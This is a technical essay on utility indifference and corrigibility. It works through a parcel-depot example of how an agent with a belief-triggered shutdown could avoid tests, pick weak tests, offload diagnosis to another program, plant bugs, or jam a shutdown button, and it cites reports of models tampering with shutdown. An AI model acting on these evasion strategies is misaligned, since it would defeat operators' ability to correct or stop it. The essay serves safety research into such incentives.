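# Utility indifference for agents told to shut down or accept correction when they learn of a flaw

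## Background: expected utility, shutdown and the value of information

Utility indifference is a technique for building artificial agents that have no reason to resist correction. The designer adds a compensating amount to the agent's utility, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not people switch it off or change its goal. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the technique, and most of the literature since then concerns a shutdown button that a person presses. The technique might also be useful for an agent with a standing order to shut down, or to accept correction, once it comes to believe that its own goal or design is flawed. Because something that agent learns triggers its shutdown, its behaviour depends both on why agents resist shutdown and on when they benefit from gathering information.

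### Why a maximiser resists shutdown

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that such an agent "prefers" one option to another need only mean that the first has higher expected utility.

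Suppose an agent runs a parcel depot, and its utility is the number of parcels in the depot's log at the end of the day. The designers wanted sorted parcels and used the log as a stand-in. The agent assigns a 10% probability to a flaw, a bug that makes the log show 150 parcels when only 100 have gone through. A full day's work therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105. Shutting down early has a utility of 20, the number of parcels already in the log.

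Suppose the operators now have a shutdown button, and the agent expects them to press it with probability 10%, whether or not there is a bug. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects to deliver 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 20 = 96.5 parcels. If it takes the time to jam the button, which means delivering 2 fewer parcels, it expects to deliver 103. It therefore jams the button because it expects to deliver more parcels that way, not because it fears death. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

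The same calculation gives the agent a reason to resist a change of goal. Suppose the operators want to replace "parcels in the log" with "parcels actually sorted". An agent with the new goal would fix any bug it found, so the log would show 100 whatever happened. By the current goal 100 is worse than 105, so the agent would give up almost 5 logged parcels to stop the change, even if it knew what its designers meant. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent that maximises U and learns that its programmers intended some other goal still rates the switch by U, which makes the switch look bad.

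The depot's figures are invented, but the pattern is general and does not depend on expected utility. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers; agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference; and the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later. Some existing systems behave similarly, whether or not they maximise anything. According to *ShutdownMod* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues found that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

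### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they study the crudest kind of correction, an off button. In their model the agent takes one action, the programmers press the button or leave it, the agent observes which, and then it takes a second action. The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine the two into a single utility function that meets five requirements:

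1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. When it builds helpers or successors, it has an incentive to build only ones that also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. However, the agent's choices can then depend on how large the values in U_S are relative to those in U_N. Adding 50 to every value in U_S makes no difference to an agent that has only U_S, since every option rises equally, but it can change the choices of an agent that may end up under either function, because it raises only the outcomes in which the button is pressed.

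In the depot, the agent jams the button whenever the shutdown payoff is below 85, because 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 85 equals the 103 it gets by jamming. If the shutdown payoff is above 105, the agent does better with the button pressed. Between 85 and 105 it leaves the button alone, but this range narrows as the utility lost by jamming falls. Soares and colleagues prove in general that for any way of making the press less likely, even one that loses some utility, the agent will use it if the shutdown payoff is low enough, and that it will likewise use any way of making the press more likely if the payoff is high enough. They consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

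Soares and colleagues reject penalizing the agent for touching the button, because a penalty does not remove the incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. The agent would then have a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition does not cover. They argue that designers should not build a system that runs this search, even if the search would fail. Utility indifference aims to remove the incentive by adding a compensation term to U_S, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

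*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a certain class of decision problems. These problems include an off action, after which the agent earns no reward, and an action that overwrites the agent's future rewards with a large constant. The proof covers agents that maximise one discounted stream of reward, so it doesn't rule out other designs.

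### Credence and conservation of expected evidence

The depot agent's 10% is a credence, meaning its degree of confidence in a proposition. The standard Bayesian rule for changing credences is conditionalisation. On learning E, the agent's new credence in H is its old credence in H given E:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \wedge E)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose the depot has a spot check that sounds an alarm 90% of the time if the bug is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. The agent expects an alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of that probability comes from cases where the bug is there, so an alarm raises the agent's credence in the bug from 10% to 50%. Silence, with probability 0.82, lowers it to about 1.2%. The probability-weighted average of the two later credences is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012, or 10% again.

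It always does, because

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

and the right-hand side is just the average of the possible later credences. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule its name. His main consequence is that no plan for gathering evidence, however cunning, lets an agent expect to end up more confident of a fixed proposition on average, or less. A check that will very probably reassure can reassure only slightly, and the small remaining chance of bad news has to carry a large shift.

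### What free information is worth

The value of information is the expected utility an agent gains by learning something before acting. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that when the information is free, this value is never negative for an expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

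Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a horse race. You can bet on horse A, bet on horse B, or stay out. A bet wins 1 dollar if you are right and loses 2 if you are wrong. The horses look evenly matched, so either bet has an expected value of minus 50 cents and you stay out. But A is 75% likely to win in rain, B is 75% likely to win in sunshine, rain and sunshine are equally likely, and you can get an accurate forecast for free. With the forecast, you bet on the favoured horse and expect to win 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2, or 25 cents, instead of the zero you get by staying out, so the forecast is worth 25 cents.

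The proof takes a few lines. Write *s* for the possible states of the world, *e* for the possible results of looking, and *a* for the available actions. Let

$$g(e,a) = \sum_s P(s \wedge e)\,U(a,s)$$

be the contribution that result *e* makes to the expected utility of action *a*. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for every result, and gets the largest sum it can that way. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result separately. So the comparison is

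$$\sum_e \max_a g(e,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e g(e,a)$$

and the left side cannot be smaller, because each of its terms is at least as large as the matching term on the right. The two sides are equal only if some one action is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare it to a government choosing tax rates: if it can pick the best regime for each state, total income cannot come out lower than under the best single regime for the whole country.

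Nobody disputes the algebra. Philosophers do dispute whether the theorem describes real choices, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, flatly calls the general conclusion false. Since the proof is valid, a counterexample has to break one of its assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility with precise credences. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or whose credences are ranges, sometimes do better by not looking.
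- Learning changes only the agent's credences. Its utility function stays fixed, and so do the actions open to it.
- Looking does not disturb the thing in question. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
- The states do not depend on which action the agent takes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this condition along with dynamic consistency and a technical one on the agent's prior probabilities. It fails in many games, where one player's action shifts the odds of what the others do. Skyrms adds that the theorem also fails for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about the state of the world.
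- The possible results of looking do not overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock face with 60 positions, where a glance narrows the hand down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of them even, so it favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?". The same happens at every position, and someone who knows this beforehand should bet without looking, or not bet.
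- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation and then choose the best action.

Neth disputes the last of these. His character Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin, winning 1 dollar or losing 2, or stay out. She may watch the first flip for free. If she updates properly, the first flip makes no difference and she stays out, which is worth zero. But she gives some small probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy and becoming 90% sure that the second flip will differ from the first. She would then take a bet that she now values at minus 50 cents. Watching is therefore worth −ε/2 to her, and she should not watch. Her doubt is enough to give this result, even if she would in fact update perfectly every time.

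The information in that example was useless to begin with, so Neth gives Ann a second coin, of unknown bias, whose first flip is evidence about its second. Ann thinks she might overreact to the first flip. With the bets Neth offers her, she should watch it as long as the chance of overreacting is below one in seven. Neth's general theorem is that if an agent has any doubt that it will conditionalise, there is some choice in which it should refuse some piece of free information, provided that its mistakes in updating have no systematic link to which action is actually best. The theorem guarantees only that such a case exists, and a slightly doubtful agent can still have good reason to look at free information in most of the choices it faces.

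This doubt is reasonable for a machine. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) notes that exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable, so real systems will at best approximate it. It also notes that any physical updating mechanism can break. An agent that models itself accurately should assign some probability to updating inexactly and some to its updating mechanism breaking.

That paper also distinguishes learning from deferring. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot unsure of what a person wants does best to propose its plan and let her veto it, by reasoning "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem. Neth objects that the veto changes the robot's options as well as its credences, because a robot that has deferred and heard "no" can no longer go ahead. In his example, a robot is 90% sure that Alice wants a hotel room. Booking it outright is worth 40, and asking her first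 is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answers mislead more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better to book without asking. It would still be willing to hear her opinion if it were free to ignore it.

### A button and a belief

In Soares and colleagues' model, someone outside the agent decides whether to press the shutdown button, and the agent then learns whether it was pressed. The agent can change the probability of a press only by acting on the button or the people near it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any shutdown request, but the request still comes from someone else.

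A belief trigger switches the agent from U_N to U_S when its credence in a flaw reaches a set threshold, without anyone having to ask. A designer could also tie the goal to the flaw itself, whatever the agent believes about it. Suppose the threshold in the depot example is 50% and the agent can also run a test that reveals the bug for certain. If it runs the test, the trigger fires with probability 10%. If it runs the spot check instead, the probability is 18%, because every alarm, including a false one, raises its credence to exactly 50%. If it runs neither and gets no other evidence of the bug, the trigger never fires.

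Conservation of expected evidence keeps the average credence at 10% in all three cases, but the probability of firing can be anywhere from zero to 20%. A higher probability would require an average credence above 10%. The agent can therefore influence whether its credence crosses the threshold by choosing what to investigate, even though it cannot change the average. The papers on shutdown buttons do not work out this case, though it follows from the arithmetic.

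The five requirements also need reinterpreting. The third forbids the agent to cause its own shutdown, which makes sense for a button. But an agent with a belief trigger causes its own shutdown whenever an honest test reveals a real flaw, as its designers intend. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is closer to what these designers need because it drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that an agent might rightly encourage a shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Designers would still want to rule out faked evidence. Violations of the second requirement also become harder to detect, because an agent that never runs a test may just look busy, while jamming a button leaves physical evidence.

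## How a belief trigger gives the agent a reason not to know

Suppose the depot agent has a belief trigger with the 50% threshold, and the test that is certain to reveal the bug, if there is one, is free. If the agent never tests, it works all day and expects 105 logged parcels, as before. If it tests, nine times in ten it finds no bug and finishes with 100, and one time in ten it finds the bug and shuts down at 20, so it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The agent would therefore give up to 13 logged parcels to avoid the test.

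Without the trigger, the same test would be worth zero, because the agent would work all day whatever the result. The whole 13 comes from the trigger and equals the probability of the bug times what the agent loses by shutting down when the bug is present, 0.1 × (150 − 20). Days without a bug add nothing, since the agent gets 100 on those days whether or not it runs the test.

So the more the flaw inflates the score, the more the agent expects to lose by testing. If the bug made the log show 1,050 parcels instead of 150, the agent would give up 103 to avoid the test. If the bug made the log lose parcels and show only 10, the agent would expect 91 without the test and 92 with it, so it would run the test. The trigger therefore discourages the search for flaws that inflate U_N, which are the flaws designers have most reason to worry about when they use a log as a stand-in for sorted parcels.

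The agent also has a reason to avoid information unrelated to the bug if getting it would reveal the bug too. Say an inspection would reveal the bug and also find jams in the sorting belts, and clearing the jams would gain 5 parcels on average. The agent would lose 13 parcels and gain 5, so it skips the inspection. The operators see the agent neglecting maintenance, with no obvious sign of why.

The agent has this reason not to know only if it foresees its own trigger. An agent that never models its own shutdown would run the test as readily as any other test, but designers can hardly count on an agent not to model its shutdown if it is capable enough to investigate its own design.

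### Why Good's theorem gives no protection

Good's theorem assumes a fixed utility function, and Neth explicitly sets aside cases in which learning changes what someone values. A belief trigger is such a case. The proof needs each possible result of looking to contribute at least as much as it would have without looking, but a result that fires the trigger contributes only the value of shutdown:

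$$\underbrace{0.9 \times 100}_{\text{no bug}} + \underbrace{0.1 \times 20}_{\text{bug, agent looked}} \;<\; \underbrace{0.9 \times 100}_{\text{no bug}} + \underbrace{0.1 \times 150}_{\text{bug, agent did not look}}$$

The first terms match. The second terms are 2 and 15, and the proof requires 2 to be at least 15, so it fails.

Folding U_N and U_S into a single rule keeps the utility function fixed but makes it depend on the agent's own beliefs. The rule counts logged parcels if the credence stayed below 50%, and the shutdown payoff otherwise, so looking now changes what a full day's work is worth. Schwarz gives a counterexample with the same structure. A reader would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and can first read a free, accurate plot summary that names the villain. She is better off without the summary, because knowing who the villain is would spoil her enjoyment, whoever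 it is. Similarly, in the depot, a full day's work with the bug present is worth 150 only as long as the agent doesn't believe the bug is there.

Neth also notes in a footnote that Good himself found in 1974 that the argument fails when you decide whether somebody else should learn something before they choose. The depot agent is in a similar position, because after a positive test the agent that acts on the result has a different goal, even though it runs on the same machine.

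Economists have studied people in a similar situation. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a consumer whose preferences are inconsistent over time and who can find out for free how much a product will harm them later. A consumer who cannot commit to future choices may stop learning before they know the answer. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) illustrates this with nonsmokers who overestimate the danger of smoking and avoid accurate figures because they fear the figures would tempt them to start.

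They also report an experiment by Woolley and Risen, who offered museum visitors a free bet on a student's grade that could pay up to 25 dollars. When the bet was on the student doing badly, 57.8% of visitors declined to find out how much it would pay, compared with 42.9% when it was on the student doing well. Apparently many visitors found a bet against the student distasteful and didn't want to know how tempting it was. People also avoid information simply because bad news is unpleasant. The arithmetic above gives the depot agent a reason to avoid information even if it has no such feelings.

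### Ways to avoid the trigger

The agent's simplest way to avoid knowing is to skip the test. Golman and colleagues reserve the term "active" avoidance for people who know that information is available and would turn it down even if it were free. They point out that this is hard to establish in practice, because most information takes time, money or effort to get, and people can use that as an excuse. The depot's test is free, but a real one would take time, so the agent could use the same excuse.

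Designers might respond by requiring a test every morning, but the agent could then choose a test too weak to raise its credence to the threshold. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so an alarm has to be at least nine times as likely with the bug as without it to raise the credence to 50%. The spot check's alarm is just strong enough. If a weaker check's alarm sounds 80% of the time with the bug and 20% of the time without it, hearing it raises the credence only to 31%, so the trigger doesn't fire and the agent still expects 105.

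A second independent alarm from the weak check would raise the agent's credence to 64%, which is above the threshold, so the agent has to stop checking after one alarm. At its credence of 31% after that alarm, it expects to lose 0.31 × 130, or about 40 parcels, by taking the certain test, compared with 13 before the alarm. Below the threshold, the agent will therefore give up more parcels to avoid the test as its suspicion of the bug grows.

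The trigger responds only to the agent's own credence, so the agent can also let another system learn about the flaw. It could give the log to a separate diagnostic program, with instructions to deal with whatever it finds and not report back. The program might then establish that the bug exists while the agent's credence stays at 10%. The agent must also avoid observing what the program does, because a Bayesian agent that sees the program act as if it had found a bug will raise its credence.

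People also avoid information to preserve plausible deniability. Golman and colleagues describe a taxpayer who believes he is entitled to a deduction and doesn't consult an accountant, because the accountant could only convince him that he isn't. The law partly addresses this by holding people responsible for dangers they could reasonably be expected to know about. A trigger that depends only on what the agent actually believes doesn't cover flaws the agent could reasonably be expected to know about but doesn't.

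Their example of an organisation is more like the depot. A programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay used a computer model to assess its own effects. According to the model, the water kept improving, but samples showed no discernible change. Little money went into field measurements that could have shown which was right, and the model's improvements became the benchmark for success.

Agents that update imperfectly have more ways to avoid the belief that triggers shutdown or correction. Golman and colleagues list inattention, biased interpretation and forgetting among the ways people avoid conclusions they already have the evidence for. An ideal Bayesian agent cannot do any of these, but a real agent might delete a file before processing it.

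### How far the choice of test can move the trigger

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculate how much influence someone gains by choosing which test to run. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the full result. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals the truth.

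The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

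He can't get more than 60%. Let *p* be the prior credence, *t* the threshold, and *q* the probability that the credence reaches the threshold. When it does, it is at least *t*, and otherwise it is at least zero. The average has to equal *p*, so

$$p \ge q\,t \quad\text{and therefore}\quad q \le \frac{p}{t}$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that any spread of later credences that averages to the prior can be produced by some test. An agent free to design its own tests can therefore set the probability of triggering anywhere from zero to *p*/*t*. In the depot the maximum is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. A check reaches this maximum if it always sounds when the bug is there and sounds one time in nine when it isn't.

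| What the agent runs | Alarm if bug | Alarm if no bug | Trigger fires | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0% | 105 |
| Weak check, once | 80% | 20% | 0% | 105 |
| Certain test | 100% | 0% | 10% | 92 |
| Spot check | 90% | 10% | 18% | 86.1 |
| Check that fires most often | 100% | 11% | 20% | 84 |

The agent prefers the certain test to the spot check, because false alarms shut it down on days when it could have logged 100 parcels. But it doesn't always prefer more accurate tests. A check that never gives a false alarm but catches only one bug in ten would fire 1% of the time, and the agent would lose only 1.3 parcels.

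The result about prosecutors rests on the strong assumption that the sender cannot hide or distort the findings once they are in. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for prosecutors by citing a Supreme Court ruling on disclosure. The assumption holds more easily for an ideal agent whose trigger responds to its own credence, since such an agent cannot see a result and keep it from affecting the trigger, so any avoidance has to happen before it looks.

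Designers can change the range by moving the threshold, but either direction has drawbacks. With a threshold of 80%, the trigger can fire at most 12.5% of the time. At 20%, it can fire up to half the time and weaker tests can set it off, but four out of five alarms that only just reach the threshold are false. At 10% or below, the trigger fires before the agent has done anything.

The agent may not be free to design its own tests. In Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, a leader can only draw standard pieces of evidence, one after another, and decide when to stop. Everybody sees each piece as it arrives. Starting from credence *p*, the probability of reaching an upper level *H* before a lower level *L* is

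$$\frac{p-L}{H-L}$$

An agent that keeps gathering evidence until its credence in the bug is either 50% or almost zero sets off the trigger 20% of the time, the same maximum as before. If it gives up once its credence falls to 5%, the probability drops to 11%. As long as each piece of evidence is small, its exact strength doesn't affect these probabilities, because weaker evidence only makes the agent take longer to reach a stopping point. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025) studies threshold persuasion when evidence takes time and delay is costly. There too, as the title suggests, the sender influences the outcome by deciding when to stop, not by blurring the evidence.

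Brocas and Carrillo stress the difference between hiding evidence and not collecting it. Others can assume the worst when someone withholds a result, but there is no result to infer if that person never looked. The depot's operators may notice that the agent has stopped testing, and may guess why, but they cannot infer from this whether the bug is there.

They can do better by testing for themselves. In the model, once the decision-maker can buy information cheaply enough, the leader has to supply more of it, and his advantage disappears as her cost falls to zero. The depot's operators would have another problem, because a belief trigger fires only if the agent learns the result, and the agent would give up as many as 13 parcels to avoid learning it.

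### When shutdown is worth more than continuing

If U_S makes shutdown worth 200 instead of 20, the incentive reverses. The certain test is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110, which is 5 more than not testing. But the spot check is worth 118.5, and the check that fires most often is worth 120. The agent would sacrifice up to 15 parcels for that last check, even though half its alarms are false, because each false alarm replaces a day worth 100 with a shutdown worth 200.

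When shutdown is worth between 125 and 150, the agent declines the certain test but runs the check that fires most often. With shutdown worth 140, for example, the expected value is 104 with the certain test and 108 with the other check. The certain test fires only when the agent is certain of the bug, and continuing would then be worth 150. The other check fires at a credence of 50%, where continuing is worth only 125. No single shutdown payoff can therefore make the agent neutral about every test, because the payoff it would need depends on the credence at which the trigger fires.

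The 20% limit holds only if the agent cannot affect whether the bug exists. An agent that can write to the depot's software could plant a bug, become certain of it, and collect 200 every time. With a belief trigger, this is equivalent to an agent pressing its own shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives a reason for letting agents encourage shutdown, but that reason doesn't apply to planting bugs or to choosing tests for their false alarms.

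### Cake or death

Armstrong identified a similar problem in agents that learn their values from people. He called it "cake or death", after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The blog post *Cake, or death!* describes the problem, and *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) formalizes it. An agent thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be correct. One gives it 1 for every cake it bakes, and the other gives it 1 for every death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct without losing any utility, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

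If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The value it expects from asking depends on how it values its later actions. In the naive version, it uses its present, divided values. If the programmer says "cake", it will bake one cake, worth 0.5, and if the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

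The repair values each outcome by the utility function the agent will have in that outcome. The cake then counts as 1 and the deaths as 3, for an average of 2, so the agent asks. But if it works out beforehand that the programmer would say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves it undecided and free to cause three deaths, still worth 1.5, so again it doesn't ask. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

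The depot agent fails in both ways. Shutting down leaves 20 parcels in the log, so shutdown is worth 20 under both U_N and U_S, and the agent avoids the test whichever function it uses. If U_S made shutdown worth 200, an agent that judged by its present goal would still avoid the test, but the repaired agent would seek it out.

Armstrong calls the general problem motivated value selection, in which an agent uses its present values to influence which values it will come to have. It might ask only certain people, ask when they are tired, or phrase a question to get the answer it needs. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the channel and supply its own answers. Armstrong also notes the reverse case, in which an agent that could make three cakes but only one death would give up some utility to have someone confirm that cake was right.

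A commenter on the blog post objected to the last step, arguing that an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" has all the evidence it needs to conclude that cake is right. Someone replied that the model defines a world by what actually happens in it, and in the world where the agent never asks, nobody says "cake". The commenter accepted this but said the problem seems to go away if a world also includes what would happen under each of the agent's other choices. Another commenter suggested giving an agent that doesn't ask the same expected probabilities as one that does, but noted that this is harder with several advisers.

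The objection correctly describes how a sensible agent should reason about its values, but it doesn't solve the problem with a belief trigger. The trigger changes the agent's goal only if the agent's credence actually reaches the threshold, regardless of what a test would have shown.

Armstrong's own remedy extends conservation of expected evidence to values. Let C(*u*) be the statement that *u* is the correct utility function. For every action *a*, the agent's expected later credence in C(*u*) should equal its present one:

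$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

In that case, an agent that expects to hear "cake" already values cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. The depot's trigger violates the analogous condition, because the agent's choice of test changes the probability that it ends up following U_S. In later terminology, the firing of the trigger is a riggable event.

This condition turns out to be too weak. Armstrong's next agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy one, worth 1.5. Then a reliable source tells it that the right value is the hard one, so it will make only one, worth 1. Its credences in cake and death are still even, as the condition requires, yet it would have been better off not hearing this. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact *h*:

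$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big] = P(C(u)\mid h)$$

The depot's bug combines fact and value in the same way, since it determines both what the log will show and whether the agent should shut down. If the bug is there, running the certain test guarantees that the agent ends up with U_S, and running no test guarantees that it keeps U_N.

Armstrong shows that an agent meeting the stronger condition never avoids free information about its values. He admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. He therefore turns, in the same paper, to utility indifference, adapting it from shutdown buttons to changes of goal.

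## How the compensation term is built

Adding a constant to U_S does not change how the agent behaves once it has switched to U_S, so designers can choose the constant for its effect on the agent before the switch. The right constant is hard to find because it depends on what the agent would otherwise have expected, which changes during the day.

### A fixed payment

The depot agent avoids the certain test because shutdown is worth only 20. Suppose the designers add 130, so that shutdown after a positive test counts as 150. Testing is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105, the same as not testing, and the agent has no reason to avoid it.

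The figure has to be 150 because the certain test fires the trigger only when the bug is there, and on those days the log would have shown 150. The figure would be only 105 for a button that the operators press whether or not there is a bug. For that simpler case, Soares and colleagues set the shutdown payoff equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button.

Fixed compensation no longer keeps the agent indifferent once its prospects change. Suppose half the sorting belts break down, so a full day will log 50 parcels, or 75 with the bug. Without the test, the agent now expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 75 = 52.5 parcels. With the test, it expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 60, so it would give up as many as 7.5 parcels for the chance of being triggered. If its prospects double instead, to 200 and 300, it expects 210 without the test and 195 with it, so it would give up as many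 as 15 to avoid the test. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. They add that the designers may not know the agent's expected utility when they build it, so the compensation could be wrong from the start.

Even when the outlook stays the same, no single amount of compensation makes the agent neutral about every test. With compensation fixed at 150, running the spot check is worth 109.5, so the agent would give up 4.5 parcels to run it, even though it can raise false alarms.

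The compensation term has to be calculated from the agent's own expectations. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the term as the highest utility the agent could expect under the normal utility function minus the highest it could expect under the shutdown utility function. Most of what follows is about which expectation to use.

### Armstrong's original construction

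In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI that people do not fully trust and a person ready to blow it up with a detonator. An AI that does not want to be blown up has a reason to seize the detonator first. The designers could give the explosion the same utility as a successful defection, but they would have to know how much the AI values defecting. If they knew that, they would set the value to zero instead.

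His alternative doesn't require the designers to understand the AI's utility function, *u*. They make the explosion depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always comes out as 1. They then adjust *u* so that the AI is indifferent to how X comes out.

The adjustment starts by sorting possible worlds into classes. Two worlds belong to the same class E if they have the same history up to X. Each class has two parts: E₁, the worlds where X comes out as 1, and E₀, the worlds where it comes out as 0. Write U(S) for the average utility of a set of worlds S, weighted by their probabilities. The new utility function *v* equals *u* everywhere except in E₁, where

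$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The first correction removes what the AI expected to get if X came out as 1, and the second adds what it expected to get if X came out as 0. The average of *v* over E₁ is therefore U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as the average of *v* over E₀.

This balance holds whatever the AI learns before X happens, because worlds in the same class look identical until then. Evidence either rules out a whole class or leaves it intact, so it cannot change the relative odds of worlds within a class. Armstrong concludes that the AI makes the same decisions before X however likely X is to come out as 1.

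Suppose a random device at the depot will shut the agent down this morning with probability 99%. Shutdown is worth 20 and a full day is worth 105, so with compensation shutdown counts as 20 − 20 + 105 = 105. If half the belts break before the device runs, the agent is in a different class of worlds, where a full day is worth 52.5 and shutdown also counts as 52.5, without anyone having to recalculate the compensation.

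Armstrong also proves that the balance holds for any collection of classes lumped together. People who have only a rough version of the AI's utility function can therefore still check the balance by comparing the two averages at whatever level of detail they can manage.

An older suggestion was to make the AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong rejects this because "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and because giving a very capable system a false belief could have unpredictable effects. Changing the utility function produces much the same behaviour while keeping the agent's beliefs true, since the agent acts as though shutdown couldn't happen. But if the designers lowered the value of carrying on to match the value of shutdown, the agent would act as though shutdown always happened. The depot agent, for example,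 would plan its mornings as if it would never be running in the afternoon.

Armstrong also warns in the 2010 report that if the AI works out, before X happens, that X cannot come out as 0, then E₀ has probability zero and computing U(E₀) means dividing zero by zero. He therefore recommends using a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, whose result the AI can't predict. His later shutdown designs keep a tiny chance that something blocks the signal, because setting that chance to zero might similarly interfere with the AI's computation of what would otherwise have happened.

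### Why a belief trigger has nothing to compare with

For a random event, dividing by zero is an accident that careful engineering can prevent. With a belief trigger it happens every time.

The agent's evidence determines its credence, and its credence determines whether the trigger fires, so the trigger fires in either all or none of the worlds with the same evidence. After a positive result from the certain test, E₀ would have to contain worlds where the agent saw that result but the trigger did not fire. No such worlds exist, so U(E₀) is undefined.

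Designers could instead group worlds by their history before the test. Each class then contains some worlds where the trigger fires and some where it doesn't, so the division is defined. But for the certain test, E₁ now holds only the worlds with the bug and E₀ only the worlds without it. The average over E₀ is 100, which doesn't measure what the agent gives up by shutting down when the bug is present. Armstrong's guarantee no longer applies either, because it needs the relative probabilities of worlds in a class to stay fixed until the event, and evidence about the bug changes them.

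One repair is to add a random element. The trigger fires when the credence reaches the threshold, and a random device then blocks the switch to U_S with some tiny probability ε. Armstrong's 2016 note *Indifference utility functions* gives the formula for a button whose press occasionally fails to change the agent's goal. With a belief trigger in place of the button, the amount added to U_S is

$$C = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{fires, switch fails}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{fires, switch succeeds}]$$

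If the certain test is positive and the switch fails, the agent keeps working and the log shows 150. So C = 150 − 20 = 130, which makes shutdown count as 150 and testing worth 105 again. Because ε is tiny, the agent nearly always shuts down.

However, a day on which the switch fails may be unusual. As *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out, people who have tried and failed to change an AI's goal may try again, try to shut it down, or panic. The depot's operators might see a positive test, notice the agent still working, and cut the power with 30 parcels in the log. Then C = 30 − 20 = 10, testing is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93, and the agent would give up as many as 12 parcels to avoid testing. That is almost as bad as no compensation. *All the indifference designs* explains that the designer wants to compare a successful change with no attempt at a change,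 but the random device provides a comparison with a failed attempt.

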